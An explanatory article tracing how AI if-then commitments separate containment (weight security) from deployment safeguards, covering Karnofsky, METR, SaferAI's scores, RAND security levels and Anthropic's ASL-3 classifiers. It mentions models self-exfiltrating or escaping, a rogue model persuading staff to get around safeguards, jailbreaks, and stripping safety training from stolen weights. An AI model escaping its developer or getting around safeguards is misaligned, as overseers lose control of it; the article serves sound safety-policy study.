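# "Containment" and "deployment" mitigations in AI if-then commitments

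## 2023 to 2024: Karnofsky's two requirements and why he asks for both

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer, or a rule that a regulator could impose, that if a model has dangerous capability X, protections Y must be in place. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays the model's release or further development until they are. Developers have written such commitments mainly for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. The protections fall into two broad groups. Deployment measures should stop users from getting dangerous help from the model. Security measures, sometimes called containment, should keep outsiders from getting hold of the model itself.

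Karnofsky asks for both because language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can be misused in two ways. First, training produces a model's weights, a very large set of learned numbers that hold nearly everything the model can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Second, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or staging a request that get past the refusals.

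*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives a general introduction to if-then commitments for new readers. Karnofsky wrote it as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he discusses, and that he has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties matter more for his judgement of how well the companies' policies fit his argument about the two kinds of protection than for the argument itself, which a reader can check step by step.

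### Earlier versions of the division

The split between misuse and theft predates the 2024 paper. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to define and publicly argue for "responsible scaling policies". These are company documents that tie protections to capabilities. The 2024 paper generalises these policies into something governments could use as well as companies.

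Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) separated "deployment risks", which come from active use of a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. For each level of danger, it listed the "containment measures" it would need before training or storing such a model and the "deployment measures" it would need before anyone used it. The word "containment" thus appeared in a company policy well over a year before the organisation SaferAI made it a category in its own scheme. Anthropic used the word to cover more than theft, since one of its examples was a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from 15 October 2024, replaced the two categories of measures with "Deployment Standards" and "Security Standards".

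METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, already contains the bioweapons example that Karnofsky later expanded. In that example, if a language model could walk would-be terrorists through biology protocols, its developer should make sure that (a) no user, inside the company or outside, can get that help, and (b) no malicious actor can steal the weights. METR thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language, which explains the resemblance.

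Governments and other companies soon made the same distinction. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed the security of model weights and the prevention of misuse as separate processes. It explained that merely developing a high-risk system can lead to harm, because the system may leak or be stolen. OpenAI followed in December with a framework under which it would deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or below after mitigations, but would continue developing those rated "high" or below. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, defended such differences by arguing that holding a model internally and letting outsiders interact with it carry different levels of risk.

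Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) then announced a policy for Google DeepMind in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The *Frontier Safety Framework* itself has separate headings for "Security Mitigations" and "Deployment Mitigations". Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind had not yet matched particular mitigations to particular capabilities and would decide case by case. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, makes the same complaint more harshly, objecting that the framework had five levels of security mitigation and four of deployment mitigation but no advance promise about when any of them would apply.

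### The tripwire and the two requirements

Karnofsky wanted an example free of the commercial and legal considerations that shape a corporate policy, and he works through a single danger. He argues that people with the right experience can make certain chemical or biological weapons on a fairly modest budget, and might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video. Few people have that experience, and fewer still would want to use it this way. He cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. A model that could coach novices as the expert does would make that help available to anyone with access to the model. He acknowledges that experts disagree about how feasible biological weapons are for a small group.

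Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the protections a "tripwire". Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to rough figures in the footnotes, the person likely has a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A substantial chance is, for instance, one greater than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but gives the losses from Covid-19 as one point of reference. These choices determine which models trigger the protections. If the imagined attacker had a biology degree, for example, a weaker model would be enough to trigger them.

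Nobody can test for the tripwire directly. The ideal experiment would give novices the model, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel to learn where novices get stuck. The most common tests in 2024 were much simpler, consisting of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may still not be, since answering questions is easier than guiding a project. Developers can therefore leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the tripwire. In September 2024 Karnofsky thought even the best models were not close to it.

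Once a model has the capability, Karnofsky sets two requirements:

- (a) The developer may deploy it only where "a determined actor would reliably fail to elicit such advice from it".
- (b) The developer may store it only where a terrorist individual or organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

He calls criterion (a) "deployment safety" and criterion (b) "model weight security". He does not use "containment" as a category, and (b) is narrower than what Anthropic had meant by that word. It covers theft by terrorists but not by states or business rivals, and it does not cover a model that escapes on its own, a possibility that came up again with the incidents of 2026. The narrow wording suits the danger of novices with weapons, but other tripwires would require protection against more kinds of thieves.

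### Why neither protection is enough alone

Storing the weights securely is not enough, because an attacker who can jailbreak the product can get the advice without them. Karnofsky described reliable refusal as an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution within any particular time, and cited UK AI Safety Institute tests that showed how easy it was to jailbreak the models of the day.

Stealing a model's weights also defeats the protection that refusals provide, because developers train a model to refuse on top of what it already knows, and further training can undo this. Karnofsky cites experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released. Anthropic assumed that someone with the weights of one of its own models could almost certainly undo the refusals for less than 1 percent of the cost of training the model. It therefore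 assigned danger levels based on a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of its refusals.

A thief also avoids the cost of training a model and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, compared the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with a running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief escapes the developer's monitoring as well, because the filters that detect misuse run on the developer's servers.

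Removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself is one deployment measure that might still work after a theft, because the thief would have little to unlock without teaching the material back. Karnofsky mentioned this approach but was doubtful about it. Developers would struggle to find all the relevant training data, the model might become worse at ordinary biology, and any later correction could mean repeating an expensive training run. Methods for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject were not yet well established.

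A small calculation shows how the two routes combine. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not Karnofsky's. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gets the dangerous help through the product, and *q* the chance that an attacker gets it by stealing the weights. If the two are independent, both attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the total exposure is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

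| | Through the product (*p*) | Through theft (*q*) | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 20% | 20.8% |
| Jailbreak defences ten times better | 0.1% | 20% | 20.1% |
| Security ten times better | 1% | 2% | 3.0% |

Even perfect refusals would leave an exposure of 20 percent. The formula is symmetrical, so it gives no general reason to prefer security to jailbreak defences. If the starting values were swapped, improving the jailbreak defences would reduce exposure more. Improving the stronger protection does very little while the weaker one stays the same.

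In practice, the two kinds of attack are not fully independent. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes some that go through the product, such as prompts that make the developer's systems execute code. If the two kinds of attack tend to succeed together, total exposure is lower than the formula gives, but never lower than the larger of *p* and *q*. The formula also treats the two failures as equally bad, which understates the relative harm of theft. A developer can patch a jailbreak, and Anthropic promised maximum response times for doing so, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

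### How to check each part

For deployment safety, Karnofsky proposes red teaming. A dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to draw the dangerous behaviour out of the model, and the developer treats its measures as sufficient only if the team fails. Anthropic had already outlined such testing in 2023, with world-class experts and prompt engineers working together for at least many dozens of hours on each topic. They would test the model as users would meet it, with its refusals and misuse detection switched on, whereas a test for the tripwire measures what the model could do without its safeguards. Red teaming is limited because a failed attack shows only that this team found nothing in the time it had. Anthropic also planned to detect misuse automatically and to keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

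Security is harder to certify by attacking it because, Karnofsky says, one weak link can undo the rest. He refers readers to a scale RAND published in May 2024. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts and catalogued 38 ways of stealing model weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five cumulative security levels, each by the attacker it should stop.

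| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
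| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

On this scale, requirement (b) is roughly SL3, the level at which RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations. But Karnofsky said a major goal of if-then commitments in general was a stronger push towards security that could resist foreign intelligence services, which means SL4 or SL5.

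RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and the experts disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are thus a rough guide, and RAND did not present them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to technical know-how, which, unlike weights, nobody can secure as a single file.

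RAND's researchers also warned that extra spending to defend against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A bribed employee can still steal the model weights from a company with excellent software security. The two-route arithmetic applies here too, with dozens of routes instead of two.

### What must be ready when, and the rule on delay

Weights need protection as soon as they exist, while restrictions on use become necessary when someone can use the model. METR had described this order in 2023, saying that strong information security is needed before it is safe to build the model, and that monitoring and restrictions are needed before anyone deploys it. METR and Anthropic both count employees as users, so the restrictions are needed even before a public launch.

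A developer that cannot provide the mitigations should, in Karnofsky's words, not "deploy or even store" a model with the tripwire capability until it can. He adds that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, since a developer that waits until the model is finished will already be storing the weights. Security is the more basic requirement because a company with secure storage can keep a model unreleased while it fixes unreliable refusals, but a company with poor security should not store the model at all, however good its refusals are.

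Such a rule works only if somebody tests the model during training. Anthropic planned to run its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to design the tests to trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin before the real threshold. If a test triggered before the containment measures were ready, training would stop. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once, and its leadership would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. In the same situation, METR asked only that the developer secure the existing weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. Karnofsky's phrase "or even store", taken literally, rules out METR's compromise.

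A developer that delays to keep its commitment may be overtaken by a rival that made none. For this reason, Karnofsky accepts that early, voluntary commitments can contain "escape clauses". In his short version, a developer may stop adhering if an actor who does not adhere is close to building more capable models. The longer wording he quotes from METR is stricter. The developer must have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, and must have exhausted the other ways of reducing the risk. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe, and work for limits that would bind every developer, itself included. A company could invoke the short version merely because it was about to lose its lead, but to use METR's version it would have to admit to an immediate danger, including from its own models.

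In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that the situation was not imminent, because the next generation of leading models would probably come from a few developers that had shown interest in such commitments. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold in the long run and wanted regulation to back them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) returns to the question in an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Karnofsky also observed that weak security makes the competitive problem worse, because a reckless actor that steals a careful developer's weights can compete without having trained a model.

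### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which removes both protections. Any user can remove the refusals, and no one needs to steal the weights. In the calculation above, *q* becomes 1 and the total exposure becomes 100 percent, whatever the value of *p*. RAND therefore sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. Anthropic expected that a model at its level of serious misuse risk might be unable to pass red teaming if it released the weights, because the red team could retrain the model.

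Karnofsky nevertheless says only that there is "a case" for a commitment never to release a model with the tripwire capability. He hesitates because open models let many people build on the technology and let researchers study its risks without depending on a company for access, which also makes it easier to criticise that company. Protecting a closed model takes money and time but still leaves the developer with a product, whereas the only effective protection for an open model is not to publish it. A risk could be large enough to justify the expense and delay but too small to justify withholding the model. He therefore leaves the question open, and suggests that people debate which capabilities should rule out release, and how to test for them, instead of whether open models are good or bad.

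That reasoning is more persuasive for milder capabilities than for his own example. Only enormous public benefits could justify releasing a model that gave a novice with $50,000 a better than one-in-ten chance of producing a catastrophic weapon. Even representatives of Meta, then probably the best-known company behind open models, had said that some dangerous capabilities could make publishing the weights irresponsible.

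## December 2024 to 2025: SaferAI's containment, deployment and assurance categories

Karnofsky's September paper examined one danger and two protections. Three months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six tripwires and gave three examples of protections demanding enough to need a commitment in advance. Two of these, deployment safety and model weight security, were already in the September paper. The third is "assurance against rogue AI". "Rogue" is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's word for a system that seeks power in pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. Karnofsky defines assurance as a strong plan for avoiding such behaviour, detecting it or effectively countering it, ideally with fairly wide agreement among alignment researchers that the plan is sound. He adds that the science is young and that it is unclear how or when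 anyone could do this reliably.

He restricts the list to demanding protections because a developer that can remove a risk quickly and cheaply can do so as soon as the risk looks plausible, without an if-then commitment. He also looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

### How the required strength rises with the tripwire

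The same two protections recur under most of the six tripwires, but the opponent changes.

| Tripwire: an AI model that can... | What the protections must achieve |
|---|---|
| advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Users reliably fail to elicit the help, and the weights are secure |
| lift several moderately resourced state weapons programs to the level of top experts | Both protections hold against concerted attempts with state support |
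| lift a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services | Very strong versions of both may be necessary, depending on how far the model also helps defenders |
| dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities | Much the same as for state hacking |
| make professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for its effect | Depends on the case: either protection against determined states, or wide permission to use the model |
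| automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Weights secure against strong espionage programs, a plan against rogue AI, and possibly regulation and international coordination |

A model useful to state weapons programs has to withstand both theft and jailbreaking by attackers who may have a government's resources. A developer that has met the September standard, which concerned terrorists, has therefore not met this one, even though both commitments use the same two headings.

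Persuasion is an unusual case because, if developers forbid political persuasion, the people who gain most from a persuasive model may be those willing to break the rules or steal the weights. Karnofsky therefore suggests that the best mitigation might sometimes be to allow this use widely, though he notes that this could help the rich turn money into political power. He also raises the possibility that a rogue model could persuade the company's own employees to help it get around the safeguards.

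The third protection matters most for automated AI research. A model that could do the work of a leading company's research teams might speed up progress so much that methods of building AI change quickly, along with the risk that models develop dangerous goals. Refusing harmful requests and guarding against theft would not address that risk, because the model could cause harm without a malicious user or a thief.

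### SaferAI's three categories

In February 2025, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also set out three kinds of protection in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Nearly all of the researchers worked at SaferAI, and they wanted AI developers to adopt the methods of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cite Karnofsky's September paper for the if-then logic, but that paper has no third category. They do not cite the December paper, which does, so the similarity between the two lists is not evidence that they borrowed from it.

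Their categories are:

- **Containment measures** control who has access to the model, largely through information security. For risks of losing control of an AI system, they also include containing an agentic model, meaning one that can take actions itself. The examples are extreme isolation of the storage that holds the weights, strict lists of permitted software, and advanced programs against insider threats.
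- **Deployment measures** control the potential for misuse and the model's tendency to cause accidents. The examples are filters on what goes into and comes out of the model, training for safe behaviour, and checks on who the customers are.
- **Assurance processes** provide positive evidence that a model will not cause harm once it has the capability to do so. The examples are interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, good enough to detect deception reliably, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof.

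SaferAI's first two categories are broader than Karnofsky's first two requirements. Containment covers both theft and a model that acts against its developer from inside the developer's own systems. However, all three examples come from RAND's work on the theft of weights. Some might also restrain such a model, but Campos and colleagues give none designed for that purpose. Deployment measures are broader than deployment safety because they also cover accidents, in which nobody is trying to elicit harmful behavior. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files through a misunderstanding would fall under SaferAI's category but outside a test of whether determined users can jailbreak the model.

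Karnofsky's third category is a plan, which can include countering a rogue system, whereas SaferAI's third category, assurance, refers to evidence about the model. The argument for needing this evidence is that the tests developers now rely on are reassuring only when a model fails them. A model that fails a test of hacking skill, for example, cannot do the harm. Once models pass such tests, developers have to show that a capable model will still behave safely.

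Campos and colleagues say that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave high safety guarantees for large language models. They ask developers to provide credible plans for creating such processes and to document the underlying assumptions. But their general rule is that development must stop whenever a developer cannot reach the required level of protection. A developer that followed both literally would have to stop development once assurance became necessary and could not resume until such a process existed.

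The categories are not sequential either. A loss of control could happen during training, so the framework calls for monitoring and protections well before deployment. It also recommends doing most of the risk management work before the final training run, because strong containment takes a long time to build and a company with a finished model is under commercial pressure to meet its release date.

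### Risk tolerance, risk indicators and control indicators

Karnofsky describes the required protections with phrases such as "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely". SaferAI wants numbers where possible, and reaches them in three steps.

The developer begins with a **risk tolerance**, the highest level of risk it will accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a described scenario with a probability attached, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the figure through a democratic process. Their example is American aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

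Next the developer chooses **Key Risk Indicators** (KRIs), which are measurable proxies for risk. The most important is the model's capability, which could be measured as a score on a set of tasks. Others come from outside the company, such as a rise in the use of language models for cybercrime. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm, so SaferAI suggests asking experts to link the two. For example, a panel could judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it added 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Those tasks would then form the test.

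**Key Control Indicators** (KCIs) measure how well the protections work. Each KRI threshold has a matching KCI threshold, and together they form an if-then commitment. If the model reaches the KRI threshold, the protections must reach the matching KCI threshold.

The framework says that any two of the three quantities determine the third. To see why, let *k* be the model's capability, *c* the strength of the protections and *T* the tolerance. A risk model, which breaks a route to harm into steps and estimates each one, gives the remaining risk *R*(*k*, *c*). This rises with capability and falls as protections improve, and the developer needs

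*R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*.

As an invented example, suppose a model without protections would create a 20 percent yearly chance of some catastrophe, and protections remove a share *c* of that chance. The remaining chance is 20% × (1 − *c*).

- With this model and a tolerance of 1 percent, the protections must remove at least 95 percent of the risk.
- With this model and protections that remove only 90 percent, the developer is accepting a 2 percent chance, whether it says so or not.
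- With 90 percent protections and a tolerance of 1 percent, the developer can build only a weaker model, one that would bring at most a 10 percent chance when unprotected.

Campos and colleagues think the last case is the most common, because few protections exist for the gravest risks and the developer has to take their strength as given and adjust the capability of its models. The middle case explains their complaint about current practice. A company that publishes no risk tolerance still has one, implied by the models it builds and the protections it chooses, but outsiders can hardly tell what it is.

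### The Cybench example and what it leaves out

The paper gives one fictional pair of thresholds. If a model reaches 60 percent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and well-resourced terrorist groups. The purpose is to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. The Cybench score is the KRI threshold, the security level is the KCI threshold, and the limit on the yearly chance of damage is the tolerance.

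Security level 3 is a containment threshold, so it does not cover jailbreaks by paying customers. The example therefore meets its 1 percent target only if the risk from customers is negligible or a second threshold covers it. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring deployment protections by a score on a jailbreak benchmark before release or by the number of jailbroken interactions per month afterwards.

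A second threshold could limit jailbroken conversations about serious hacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that security level 3 leaves a 0.4 percent yearly chance of $500 million in damage through theft. That leaves about 0.6 percentage points of the 1 percent tolerance for damage through customers. If each such conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to that much damage, the developer can allow 600 a year, or 50 a month. The full commitment would then be that if the model reaches 60 percent on Cybench, the developer must have security level 3 and allow no more than 50 such conversations a month. If the model might also launch attacks on its own initiative, the developer would have to reserve part of the same 1 percent for that risk and set a matching assurance threshold.

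The figure of 1 in 100,000 is the main difficulty, because there is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes to calculate it from. A figure ten times higher would cut the allowance to five conversations a month. The monthly count may also be too low, since a developer can count only the jailbreaks it notices, and an attacker skilled enough to cause the damage may be skilled enough to avoid detection.

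SaferAI's framework notes in its Cybench example that such links between capability and risk remain challenging to establish, and it concludes that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. For containment, it accepts RAND's levels as a fallback, provided that outside auditors check the level a company claims. Those levels rank defences but don't estimate how likely a theft is. The three-way relationship is logically sound, but in 2025 nobody could fill it in with reliable numbers. It can still be used to find which number a company's policy is missing.

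### How twelve companies scored

SaferAI applied the framework to real policies in December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Scores on each criterion go from zero, if the policy does not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". In the latest version, from March 2026, overall scores run from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent.

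The overall scores also cover matters such as company governance. The marks for the three kinds of protection are these, with companies in order of overall score:

| Company | Containment | Deployment | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 40% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| G42 | 34% | 30% | 2% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 40% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% | 5% |
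| Amazon | 74% | 25% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 30% | 19% | 7% |
| Magic | 6% | 15% | 5% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Median | 27.5% | 25% | 6% |

Amazon scored highest on containment. It described its security infrastructure over nearly three pages, named encryption standards, and used formal methods to verify some of the measures. Anthropic and OpenAI lost marks because they described security in detail for less dangerous models but much less fully for more dangerous ones. xAI and Naver scored lowest. xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Naver described no containment measures.

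Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for the highest deployment score. Anthropic detailed its measures for one level of danger but gave only general outcomes for the next, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind listed safeguards they might use without committing to them. Five companies, including Amazon and Meta, named measures such as refusals and output monitoring but did not say which would apply at each level of capability. Naver scored lowest, with 10 percent, the mark for barely acknowledging a subject. No company scored above 25 percent for proof that its deployment measures were good enough.

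OpenAI scored highest on assurance because it listed properties it would want a safe model to have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Google DeepMind got credit for recognising that assurance processes rest on assumptions, including about what a model is inclined to do. Three companies scored zero. Immature science only partly explains the low scores, since one criterion requires only a credible plan to develop assurance processes, and no company scored above 25 percent on it.

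Stelling and colleagues conclude that policies specify containment more precisely than deployment. They suggest this is because security teams can borrow from established cybersecurity, while deployment safety has no such precedent. The best policies do show this gap, scoring 74 percent on containment and 40 percent on deployment. But the median scores are almost the same, so the typical company was about equally vague on both.

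The study also graded thresholds separately from measures, and a company could score well on one and poorly on the other. OpenAI described its security measures fairly well but scored 10 percent for its containment thresholds, because it declined to say how much security would be enough. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 percent for its containment thresholds. One of them requires that terrorists, organised criminals and state-sponsored groups be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, which is close to Karnofsky's requirement but adds states. No company scored above 10 percent on numerical deployment thresholds, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, so none of the 12 policies had a real counterpart to the second half of the Cybench commitment worked out above.

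### What the scores can show

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with strong private practices does badly if its policy is short, and detailed promises score well even if the company breaks them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, although its policy had promised to share evaluation results. They also grade only whether a policy contains a threshold, so a company could gain marks for one set too high to identify a dangerous model.

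SaferAI also wrote the standard, since the 65 criteria come from the framework of Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both papers. A company that rejects numerical risk tolerances will score poorly for that reason alone. The study discloses that SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third overall. SaferAI published its reasoning for every score, with quotations from the policies, so readers can check whether it favoured G42.

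Small differences in rank mean little. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21 percent overall and Google DeepMind at 20. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do beyond their written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The latest version also gives two different scores for an imaginary company that copied the best practice on every criterion, 54 percent in the summary and 51 percent in the results. The large gaps are more trustworthy, especially the one between assurance and the other two categories.

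Comparing successive versions of the same policy avoids some of these problems, because the standard stays fixed. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside red teaming of its safeguards. In the August version, xAI said only that it might give outside red teams fuller versions of its publications, and its score for independent checks on deployment measures fell.

Another criticism of the containment column is that none of the reasons reported for its marks concerns keeping an agent confined. Stelling and colleagues define containment as preventing both theft and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems, but the reasons they report concern encryption, staff, offices, supply chains and audits. Amazon's 74 percent is therefore a mark for describing defences against people, and is weak evidence of how well the company had prepared for the kind of incident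 that agents caused in 2026.

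## 2025: the division in company policies, its first use at Anthropic, and the law

SaferAI graded the companies' promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what the same 12 policies have in common. Two of the nine elements it lists are "model weight security" and "model deployment mitigations", which correspond broadly to Karnofsky's two requirements.

In the December 2025 edition, METR found deployment mitigations in all 12 policies and weight security in all except Naver's. In the March edition, METR counted deployment mitigations in only 11, leaving out Cohere. Capability thresholds are less common. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none, so their policies contain protections but no clear "if" to trigger them.

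The companies also differ on what they would do if protections are not ready. Six set conditions for halting both deployment and development. Naver, Amazon and xAI set them only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither. METR records only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed standard.

### How tightly three companies tie protections to thresholds

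In 2024, Google DeepMind did not promise specific protections for specific capabilities. By version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes, it had matched each threshold to a security level in line with RAND's scale. The company recommends level 2 for models that give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate a research team's work. It says the whole field would have to adopt level 4.

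These are recommendations, and the level for weapons is one step below the level 3 that Karnofsky's requirement on terrorists implies.

Google DeepMind's deployment rule is firmer about procedure than about content. The company releases a model that has reached a threshold only after an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards are good enough. Large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research needs the same approval. But the framework lists safeguards that the company "may" use, and the internal body decides how much risk is acceptable.

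Meta ties security to three levels of risk. At the "high" level, only a core research team has access to the model. This also keeps the model from customers, so the restriction serves as both containment and deployment mitigation. At the "critical" level, only a small number of experts have access, and Meta promises protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The "high" level has no such qualification, although the danger there is smaller. If Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk, it promises to stop development.

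Amazon uses a single threshold for each danger, and crossing it triggers both "Safety Measures" and "Security Measures". The security measures protect the guardrails as well as the weights. But much of the security Amazon describes is already in place, so a reader cannot easily tell what would change when a model crosses the threshold.

### Why Anthropic acted before confirming the threshold

Anthropic applied both halves of its policy on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. The relevant threshold, which resembles Karnofsky's tripwire, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical,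 biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not it had confirmed they were needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still well below the threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them.

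Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level, and did not apply ASL-3 to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less.

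Anthropic called the step precautionary, but its own policy all but required it once the company had tested the model. Version 2.2 of the policy placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to either show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or treat it as if it had crossed. Anthropic had found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. A commitment that applied only to confirmed capabilities would leave the model with weaker protections during that time. Anthropic kept the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

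### The deployment standard

The policy required Anthropic to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". In practice, Anthropic wanted the new measures to stop the model from guiding someone through a long weapons project, and did not aim to block single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. The new filters at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

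Anthropic made this choice because it had concluded, after consulting biosecurity experts, that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to carry out an attack. Such a person would need a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on nearly every question in the field without making the model's answers much worse. Anthropic therefore concentrated on making universal jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix.

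The main barrier is a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of forbidden, borderline and permitted uses, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains other language models on them. These classifiers check Claude's inputs and outputs, and can block an answer while Claude is producing it.

Slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards and can reveal jailbreaks that the live filters missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to search public forums and black markets for them. It expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days, while a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. Organisations with a legitimate need, such as some working in biology, can apply for exemptions from the filters, subject to a manual check.

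### What the tests found

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains the evidence for these measures. The largest public test used an earlier set of classifiers designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, and a grading system showed them how close each answer came. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. In an earlier trial, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

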